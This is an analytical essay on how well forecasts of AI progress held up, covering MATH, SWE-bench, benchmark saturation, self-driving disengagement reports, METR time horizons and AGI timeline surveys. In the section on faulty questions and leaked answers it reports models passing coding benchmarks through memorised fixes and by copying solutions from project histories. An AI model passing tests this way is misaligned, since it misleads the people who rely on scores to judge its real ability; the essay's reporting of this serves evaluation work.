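The 2021 forecast for MATH started near the floor and ran far too low, even though the forecasters avoided the straight-line error and expected progress to speed up. They predicted scores of 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52% for the four deadlines, a fairly even gain of 0.5 to 0.9 a year in log-odds. That shape was about right, but progress was faster: by 2025 the best systems scored above 97%, which works out at roughly 1.5 a year.

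At that pace, a score would rise from 6.9% to about 25% in a year. So only about a third of the 38-point miss came from expecting slow progress. The rest came from Minerva, which arrived well ahead of the trend.

Very low scores made the pace of progress hard to forecast. Ho and colleagues note that when nearly all the results on a test lie on the flat lower part of the curve, their method probably overestimates how hard the test is. People reading the same results can easily make the same mistake. A model that scores 7% may be years from the steep part of the curve or about to reach it, and forecasters in 2021 had very few published scores from which to judge.

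How hard a benchmark's questions are for people doesn't settle how well models will score either. One Epoch AI analyst thought 75% was a reasonable forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, because about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level. The best score by then was 40.7%. Models don't master the levels in the order students do, and they can sometimes guess an answer without a proper argument.

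On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the forecasters started from a score in the seventies and overshot. Some explicitly used an S-curve and stopped at around 90%, where they expected the test to saturate. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) did much the same formally, by extending the trend in general capability and converting the result into test scores with an S-curve. Its forecasts for January 2026 were 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench, close to the survey's 88% and 62%. Choosing the right shape of curve doesn't help much if the pace or the ceiling is wrong, and here the ceiling was in doubt.

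### Faulty questions and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 repairs to real open-source programs. A model gets a description of the problem and changes the code, and hidden tests then check the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Experienced engineers found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). One test required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, so correct repairs failed.

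Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later scored 93.9%, so at least some of those 82 tasks can be passed. If none could, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the forecast of 88% would have been unreachable. Epoch AI had also estimated that only 5–10% of tasks were faulty and doubted that faults were holding scores down.

Some models probably passed faulty tasks because they had seen the answers in training, a problem known as contamination. The fixes come from public code that companies also use as training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, which adds about six percentage points on a 500-task test. In one, its written reasoning mentioned release notes describing a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description omitted. OpenAI also used one model to question others from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found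 that all of them could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID.

Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so it is hard to know how well the 80.9% score reflects models' ability to write software. A forecaster could have predicted that ability correctly and still gotten the score wrong.

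OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That gain of 2.6 in log-odds is as large as the gain on MATH that ended with Minerva. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%, so at least ten points of the record came from broken tasks. Some broken tasks were easy to pass because their tests were too lax. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' saved histories.

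Results from the International Mathematical Olympiad are good evidence that contamination, where models memorise answers to test questions, does not explain the whole surprise about language models. The organisers set new problems every year, and AI systems reached gold-medal level in 2025 and a perfect score in 2026.

### How fast tests wear out

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results on 3,765 benchmarks for language and computer vision, up to the middle of 2021. Only about half had results from three or more dates. The researchers took the records that were long enough to have a shape, 1,079 in all, and sorted them with a clustering program:

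- 460 grew fairly continuously;
- 378 came close to their highest value early and then hardly moved;
- 241 stayed flat for a while and then rose sharply.

More than a fifth of the records therefore looked something like MATH did in 2022. A forecaster who had used these benchmarks as a reference class would have considered a jump more likely. But Ott and colleagues estimate that the database holds only about a third of all record-setting results, and missing results could make smooth progress look like a jump.

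*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language benchmarks. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the leading models' scores are too close together to tell apart and are approaching the highest level anyone has reached. Its saturation index is e^(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the uncertainty in that gap. By this measure, 29 of the 60 were highly saturated, including 43% of those less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

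The count of 29 depends heavily on how the index treats test size. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, so a 500-question test counts as if it had about 22. If five models score between 78% and 81% on such a test, the index is 0.94, in the highest band. With all 500 questions counted, it would be 0.25, in the second-lowest band. When the researchers counted every question, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although the ranking from most to least saturated barely changed. Their finding that larger tests saturate less is partly a product of the formula. Benchmarks with private test questions were not visibly less saturated, but only four of the 60 had them.

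On a saturated test, models that differ a lot can score about the same, whether near zero or near the top. Ho and colleagues note that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, though the second was far more capable, and that two much later OpenAI models, o1 and o3, would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Akhtar and colleagues add that models with equal scores may still differ in how well they handle unfamiliar inputs or how reliably they detect their own errors. These differences matter most to people who want to use a model in practice.

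### From test scores to finished work

Researchers can run a large benchmark cheaply only if a computer can mark it, so most of the forecasting questions were about tasks with checkable answers. Laboratories can also train models most easily on such tasks, so the questions that were easiest to resolve were mostly about abilities likely to improve fast.

Much useful work differs from the tasks in benchmarks. Ott and colleagues had earlier compared medical benchmarks with what clinicians said they wanted from AI, and found none for some of the most urgent needs, such as help with documentation and administrative work. Epoch AI similarly points out that RE-Bench's research tasks give quick feedback and have few things going on at once, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code.

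*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the gain from AI tools is lost between a task and a finished product. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and used Microsoft's records to see when each one adopted an AI tool. It compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. With autocomplete, the number of saved code changes rose by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer took the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone took it to 180%.

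| Developers' output after adopting all three kinds of tool | Multiple of previous level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Saved changes (commits) | 2.8 |
| Proposed changes for others to review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Releases rose by only 30%, and the researchers think this is because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to ship. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. At that elasticity, if a stage of the work depended equally on code and human review, an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26%.

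People did not use more software either. On four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps had mostly grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased on any of them. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, and its only measures of quality are ratings and downloads. Developers who adopt AI tools may also differ from those who don't, though the study found no difference in their trends before adoption.

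In 2021, a forecast that AI would raise software releases by 30% within five years would have sounded reasonable, even bold. The forecasts that proved badly wrong were about tasks where a model writes code or solves a problem and a program marks the result. But a gap between scores and use doesn't mean that use is small, since AI companies' revenue also beat the 2025 forecasts by a wide margin.

### Driving had no public test

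Nobody could score a self-driving car the way a program grades a math exam, because recorded drives don't react to the car and a fair road test takes millions of miles. The nearest thing to a public score was California's disengagement reports. The state required every company with a testing permit to report its disengagements each year, meaning the times when the software gave up control because of a fault or the test driver had to take over for safety. Journalists ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

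Google's cars averaged about 1,200 miles per disengagement in the first report, which ran to late 2015, and Waymo's averaged about 11,000 in 2018. But the companies decided which disengagements to count. Waymo replayed takeovers in a simulator and left out those it judged unnecessary. Apple's figure for 2018 was about one disengagement per mile because it counted every return to manual driving for part of the year. When it counted only the important ones, the figure fell to about one per 2,000 miles, without a comparable change in its cars.

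Companies also chose their roads, so a firm that tested on quiet suburban streets could look better than one that tested in central San Francisco. A cautious test driver made the software look worse than a relaxed one did, which discouraged caution. Tesla reported few or no miles in most years, because its customers drove a supervised system that needed no testing permit.

Even so, a careful reader of the reports would not have concluded that driverless cars were about to be everywhere. American drivers have a reported crash about once every 526,000 miles, nearly 50 times the roughly 11,000 miles that Waymo's cars averaged between disengagements in 2018. Waymo had improved ninefold in three years, and at that pace it would have needed about five more years to close the gap. The comparison overstates the gap because most disengagements would not have ended in a crash, but it shows that cars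 averaging 11,000 miles between disengagements could still be far from ready.

Academic tests of computer vision made the technology look more capable. On ImageNet, a test in which software names the object in a photograph, the best error rate fell from about 26% in 2011 to 3.6% in 2015. Karpathy, then a doctoral student, had tried the test and made errors on 5.1% of the images. Many people described the 2015 result as better than human, just as carmakers were announcing their boldest dates. But an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the system's five guesses, and the test used still photographs, where mistakes had no consequences. KITTI, a widely used set of road scenes, was recorded in and around one German city, in daylight and good weather. A high score on either test was evidence that software could recognise ordinary objects, but hardly any evidence that it could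 handle unusual situations, such as a woman wheeling a bicycle across a dark road.

Executives rarely explained their published dates, so it is hard to establish how much these scores influenced them. But no test of this kind could have shown that cars were ready. A 500-question test cannot register progress beyond 99.8%, which is about where the hard part of driving begins, since a car with that reliability per mile would fail about every 500 miles. Human drivers achieve eight nines per mile (99.999999%). Each additional nine adds about 2.3 in log-odds, so a model family that gains 1.3 a year would need about 14 years to reach that level from 50%.

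### Did saturation cause the pessimism?

Saturation can't have caused the largest miss, the 2021 forecasts for MATH, which were too low. Models still scored near the bottom of the test at the time, and a test's maximum score can only make forecasts too high, as it may have on SWE-bench Verified.

The 100% cap on benchmark scores makes low forecasts look more accurate than they were. The Metaculus crowd's 2022 forecast for the top MATH score in 2025 was only about nine points too low, but it implied at least four times as many wrong answers as the best systems gave. The error would have been more obvious if the test had contained harder problems.

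The floor probably did contribute. Models were improving while their MATH scores hardly moved, so forecasters who relied on the scores had little sign of the improvement. But the S-curve can't explain why people were also too pessimistic about events that don't depend on a percentage score, such as an AI writing a simple Python program or proving a theorem fit for a top journal.

Open Philanthropy's analysis of Metaculus questions suggests that forecasters nevertheless underestimated benchmarks most consistently. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers, and the forecasts for these showed no overall bias in either direction, because forecasts of computing power and the number of research papers were too high and offset the low benchmark forecasts. The comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that are seldom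 used for AI, and most of the questions closed before ChatGPT had much effect.

Benchmarks mainly made the forecasters' pessimism visible. A forecast of the best MATH score on 30 June 2022 could be checked that day, and scores rose so quickly that the error was clear within a year. The person who told Steinhardt's group that MATH was pointless gave no number or date, so nobody can score that remark, but the error of the contestants who forecast 12.7% is on record.

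## What do the two records imply for forecasting methods?

No forecasting method has a good long-range record on both driverless cars and language models. But the methods failed in different ways, and the differences help show when each is worth using.

| Method | Driverless cars | Language and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Company targets | Too early, in all 18 cases Brooks counted | Few on record, with misses both ways |
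| Expert surveys and papers | Private cars dated years too early | About right in 2016, too late in 2022 |
| Forecasting crowds | Wrong in both directions, on questions of a year or less | Far too low in 2021, better since |
| Superforecasters | No long-range record | Gave an average of 9.7% to what happened |
| Trend extrapolation | Almost no public data before 2016 | Fairly good a year ahead, too low when progress sped up |
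| Reference classes | Later dates than carmakers gave, but still too early | Hardly anyone used them |

An announced date is weak evidence of when a product will arrive, but a list of past announcements makes a useful reference class. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds at (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). None of the 18 executive dates that Brooks listed held, so the rule gives the next one a 1 in 20 chance. The dates were far from independent and may amount to only three or four tests, which would raise the chance to 17–20%, still far below the 99% Musk gave for 2027.

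Expert surveys worked best when the experts had recent news and a concrete task to think about. Credentials alone made little difference. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Two wordings in Grace's survey produced median dates 77 years apart, which is a good reason to ask every long-range question in more than one form and treat the spread as a minimum margin of error.

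Researchers who used digital cameras and smartphones as a reference class for driverless cars expected longer waits than carmakers did, but they still underestimated the wait. Developers of driverless cars, unlike camera makers, had to show that their products would not kill people. New medicines would have been a closer match because regulators approve them only after safety trials.

### Crowds against simple rules

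The organisers of the 2022 tournament compared its participants with two rules that need no expertise, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants did not beat either rule on the 38 questions with known outcomes. The median of everyone's forecasts beat individuals by about one standard deviation, enough to lift an average participant above roughly 84% of the others. But there is only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and it did not beat the trend rule.

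The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule must have done badly on the four AI questions, because all four outcomes were large changes. It would have done very well for cars. Someone who predicted every January that no driverless taxi service would open to the general public that year would have been right every year from 2011 to 2019 and wrong in 2020. On MATH, the same rule would have missed the June 2022 score by more than 40 points.

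A median helps because individual errors cancel out, so it can't help much when nearly everyone errs in the same direction. Extremizing, a common adjustment that moves a group's probability further from 50%, would have made the AI forecasts worse. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock used it to improve group forecasts. A diverse group's 30% might become 15% or even 10%. The reasoning is that ten advisers who all say 70% justify more confidence if they have different evidence than if they have the same evidence. Moving from 30% to 15% doubles the log-odds. The same doubling would have turned the superforecasters' 2.3% chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold by July 2025 into about 0.05%, and AI systems did win gold by then.

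Crowds have also had trouble with yes-or-no questions about AI. The 421 people in the AI Digest survey for 2025 forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its models. According to Epoch AI, the median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score was 0.52, slightly worse than the 0.5 that answering 50% every time would have scored, though three questions is a very small sample.

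Forecasters now have trends for driverless cars as well. Waymo's fleet roughly doubled in the year to September 2026. If it kept doubling every year, it would make up a tenth of American cars after about 13 more doublings, around 2040. Fleets seldom double 13 times in a row, so Waymo alone would probably take longer, though cars from Tesla and others could help driverless cars reach that share sooner.

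### Reliability needs its own trend

Suppose a car fails once every 5,000 miles one year and once every 10,000 miles the next. Failures per mile have fallen by 0.0001, and only 0.0001 remains, so a straight line through the two points reaches zero the following year. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the rate has halved and might halve again. Getting from one failure in 10,000 miles to the human rate of about one death in 100 million takes a 10,000-fold improvement:

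years = log₂(100,000,000 ÷ 10,000) = log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3

The wait depends heavily on how fast the failure rate falls. It would be 8.4 years if the rate fell threefold a year, and 4 years if it fell tenfold a year. Waymo's disengagement rate fell ninefold in the three years to 2018, and at that pace the wait would be 12.6 years. A forecaster who knew only that the pace was between twofold and tenfold a year should have given a range of 4 to 13 years.

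A demonstration ride barely narrows that range. A car that fails once in 10,000 miles finishes 99.8% of 20-mile rides without trouble, so passengers can't tell it from one that fails 10,000 times less often.

A forecast that extrapolates a failure rate has to count the same kind of failure at both ends of the trend. Most disengagements would have hurt nobody, which is partly why Waymo reached about one serious-injury crash per 90 million miles by 2026, years earlier than the disengagement trend would suggest. RAND calculated that deaths are too rare to count before a launch, so the forecast has to use something more common, such as injury crashes.

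### Forecasting in stages

A forecast of when Waymo would open in San Diego depended on both the cars and a state regulator's approval. It is better to forecast these separately, giving a probability that the regulator approves and a date that applies if it does. Readers need both, because nobody can score the date if approval never comes.

The same approach extends to longer chains. Take a made-up forecast that driverless taxis will operate in 50 American cities within eight years. The software must be able to drive in all of them (a chance of 0.8), the company must prove that it is safe enough (0.7), regulators must allow it (0.7), and somebody must pay for and build the fleet (0.6):

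0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.24

Each stage is more likely than not to succeed, but the chance that all four succeed is less than one in four. An executive thinking mostly about the software might sincerely feel 80% sure.

The main objection to multiplying the stages' chances is that the stages are correlated. If driving turns out to be easier than expected, safety will be easier to prove, regulators will be more relaxed and investors will be more generous. Multiplying the average chances therefore understates the chance that every stage succeeds. To see by how much, suppose that driving is equally likely to prove easier or harder than expected, and that each stage's average chance stays the same.

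| Stage | Average | If driving is easier | If driving is harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Proven safety | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Permission | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Build-out | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| All four | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.06 |

The average of 0.62 and 0.06 is 0.34, so the simple product was too low by nearly a third. The chance that every stage succeeds can't exceed 0.6, the probability of the least likely stage, however strong the correlation. Forecasters can also avoid the problem by estimating each stage's probability assuming the earlier ones have succeeded. In this example, those estimates would be 0.80, 0.74, 0.77 and 0.75, which multiply to 0.34 with no correction.

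The correction for correlation between stages grows quickly with the number of stages. Ten independent stages with a 0.6 chance each have a 0.6% chance of all succeeding. If each stage instead has a 0.8 chance in a favourable world and 0.4 in an unfavourable one, and the two worlds are equally likely, the chance is 5.4%, nine times as high. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* reaches the figure in its title by multiplying a long chain of probabilities. Each is conditional on the earlier steps, which in principle accounts for the correlation. In practice, it is hard to imagine that six difficult steps have already succeeded and then give the seventh a high enough probability.

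Correlations between stages can also be negative. If AI suddenly became much more capable, governments might restrict it, so success at the capability stage could lower the chance of permission. Multiplying the stage probabilities as if they were independent would then overestimate the chance of passing every stage.

### Inputs and ceilings

The data explanation suggests asking which drivers of past progress can still grow. A forecaster in 2026 who used Steinhardt's list of what had improved GPT-4 at mathematics would expect less from human-written text, which is running short, and more from generated solutions in fields where a program can check them. For driving, a forecaster in 2016 needed to ask how much a system would learn from each extra mile, rather than how many miles a company could collect.

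AI systems' own research is a newer input. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who models how AI could speed up its own development, divides the process into three steps. Better models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better models. He thinks recent evidence makes the first step look much stronger than he had believed. He is less sure about the second, because research also needs computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it could still hold progress back later.

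Because test scores saturate, forecasters should project them in log-odds and allow for broken questions. A model family that scores 80% and gains 1.3 in log-odds a year should reach about 94% the next year. If a tenth of the questions are broken, applying the same method to the other nine tenths gives about 87%. Past that point, the test can measure little further progress, and forecasters need a harder one whose scores can be linked to it.

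METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take skilled people, a scale meant to carry over from one test to the next. When it added longer tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated the scores of 14 of the 33 models it had already scored, and most stayed within their old margins of error (METR, 2026). Scoring some of the same models on both the old and new tests lets forecasters continue a trend after the old test becomes too easy.

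### How long a task can AI finish?

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, estimated a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

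METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks behind its time horizons are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic marking. The human times come from people new to the task, as a freelancer might be, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do what an experienced employee does in a day. Nor does a model have an even chance at every task as long as its horizon. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

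The gap between the two horizons gives a rough price for reliability. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. METR fits a logistic curve, which for a task of length *t* and a 50% horizon *H* has the form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *H*)^*s*)

The two horizons give *s* ≈ 0.81. On that curve, GPT-5 would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. This is a rough projection. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. Beyond 90%, each further nine of reliability shortens the task about 17-fold, or about four doublings. At a doubling every four to seven months, a model would need 16 to 29 months of progress to gain a nine on tasks of a given length. Karpathy thought each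 nine took a similar amount of work in driving, and the curve implies the same for language models, provided that horizons at every level of reliability keep growing at the same rate, as METR expects.

Forecasters have underestimated this measure too. In January 2026 the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, and continuing the trend gave a little under 20 hours by December. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes raising that forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and giving an 80% chance that the result would be below 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, though the 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because few tasks were long enough to test it.

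By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks to the scale in November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models now manage tasks of about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If the one-week figure is for 50% reliability, as METR's headline numbers usually are, models reached around the top of Cotra's range a month early. Her trend-based forecast was too low, but much closer than the forecasts people made in 2021.

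The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every 3.6 months, such an error moves a forecast date by only about four months. However, equal multiples of task length are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth was therefore easy, which makes the faster doublings since then more striking.

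### Benchmark tasks and real work

The main dispute is whether these horizons apply outside the test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, horizons projected from benchmark scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the projection was 26.7 hours, while the internal figures work out to about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the projections.

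A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half to three years of progress at the benchmark pace. If the internal figures do grow more slowly, the delay is longer and increasing.

Impossible tasks may explain some of the gap, an objection Naam discusses. Real work includes requests that are badly described or that nobody could carry out. If 15% of tasks were like that, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On GPT-5's curve, that alone would cut its measured horizon to less than a fifth of its length. To explain the whole gap this way, almost 20% of tasks would have to be impossible.

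A model's time horizon also depends heavily on how easy the work is to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, though its author had expected a factor of only four. On tasks picked at random from work inside AI companies, the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's. The same model's 50% horizon can therefore differ 40-fold or more between kinds of task, so a forecast in hours means little unless it specifies the kind.

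METR found a similar split in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress continued on tasks a computer can check, but that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks resemble the parts of driving that road-scene benchmarks missed, although missing a pedestrian can kill someone rather than just waste an hour of a researcher's time, as a poor evaluation design does.

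### Forecasts of advanced AI

The most debated forecasts of advanced AI are now about two decades apart. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the November view of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027". The group expects a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than on a team of the best human researchers with no AI. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

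The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a panel questioned in April and May held a very different view. In the survey, artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant a system that is on sale, outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical job, and costs no more than five times as much as they do. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming they would, the median forecast for when it would arrive was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

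Experts' famous 2050 date for a 50% chance of AGI assumes that AGI arrives this century. Taking the chance of that as 80%, the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Under the same assumption, experts give a 75% chance by 2065, and linear interpolation between the two dates gives an overall 50% chance by about 2057.

The panel's shorter-range answers look much like the crowd forecasts of 2021. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach eight hours by 2030. That implies a doubling about every 21 months, while METR had been measuring a doubling every four to seven months. The panel also expected around three and a half hours by the end of 2026, but METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey had even closed. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth or a sixth of the 50% horizon, a model with a 50% horizon of one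 working week would have an 80% horizon of roughly seven hours, close to the panel's forecast for 2030. Forecasters who were too pessimistic about a measure with a clear trend may well be too pessimistic about AGI, which has no such trend.

The AI Futures Project has erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%. In August 2025, a commenter on the tdko thread had pointed out that the scenario's line for the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of that year. The real figure was still 1.5 hours the following April. The group has since moved its dates earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shifted one member's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI that companies would keep even if it meant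 losing all their software engineers.

A report on Anthropic's research prompted the latest change. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, then use several methods to project when the new researcher will arrive.

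| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight line through how well AI chooses which research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does on its own | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The dates agree well, but the methods are far from independent, since most are trends in one company's figures. Trend extrapolation did better than judgement on benchmarks, so it deserves some weight here. These trends are less secure than the MATH scores because outsiders can't check them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

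The group's own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If they had fully trusted the model, they should have thought the speed-up more likely than not only if METR's estimate was more than 24 times as likely to appear with a real speed-up as without one. They treat the surprise mainly as evidence that the model was wrong. That may be correct, since models of AI progress have usually been too pessimistic, but it would be wise to give a wide range when relying on this kind of inference.

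The two groups also attach different conditions to their forecasts. If there were a 30% chance of a deliberate slowdown that pushed the date past 2027, a 50% forecast that assumes no slowdown would become 35%. Lifland and colleagues argue for a pause, and more people may agree with them as their forecast comes closer to being right.

### Which of these are forecasts about deployment?

Nearly all of these forecasts are about capability. The AI Futures Project's milestones describe what AI could replace, whether or not anyone allows it to. Time horizons measure capability at a stated level of reliability. The panel's definition of AGI also includes a price and requires that the system be on sale, but not that anyone buy it.

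Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that no one knows what time horizon would amount to a fully automated programmer, or whether any finite one would. They instead forecast capability from two measures of deployment, how much AI speeds up engineers and how much revenue AI companies earn. This avoids the benchmark problem but may introduce another, because revenue also depends on prices, competition and fashion.

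Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the best current systems, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. Someone who expects this gap to close slowly can accept every benchmark trend and still think AI will take decades to change the economy. Epoch AI notes that Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, disagrees with Lifland about how fast the gap will close, and that AI companies' fast-growing revenue is evidence against Erdil's view.

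The panel came closest to a deployment forecast when it estimated how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Experts on average gave a 70% chance to an impact at least as large as electricity's, made up of 35% for one on the scale of electricity, 24% for one like agriculture's, and 11% for one comparable to the rise of humans. But the panel's median answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Most of the experts seem to expect AI to transform society while it is still worse than good professionals at some of their work, much as Waymo opened in Phoenix long before its cars could handle every road.
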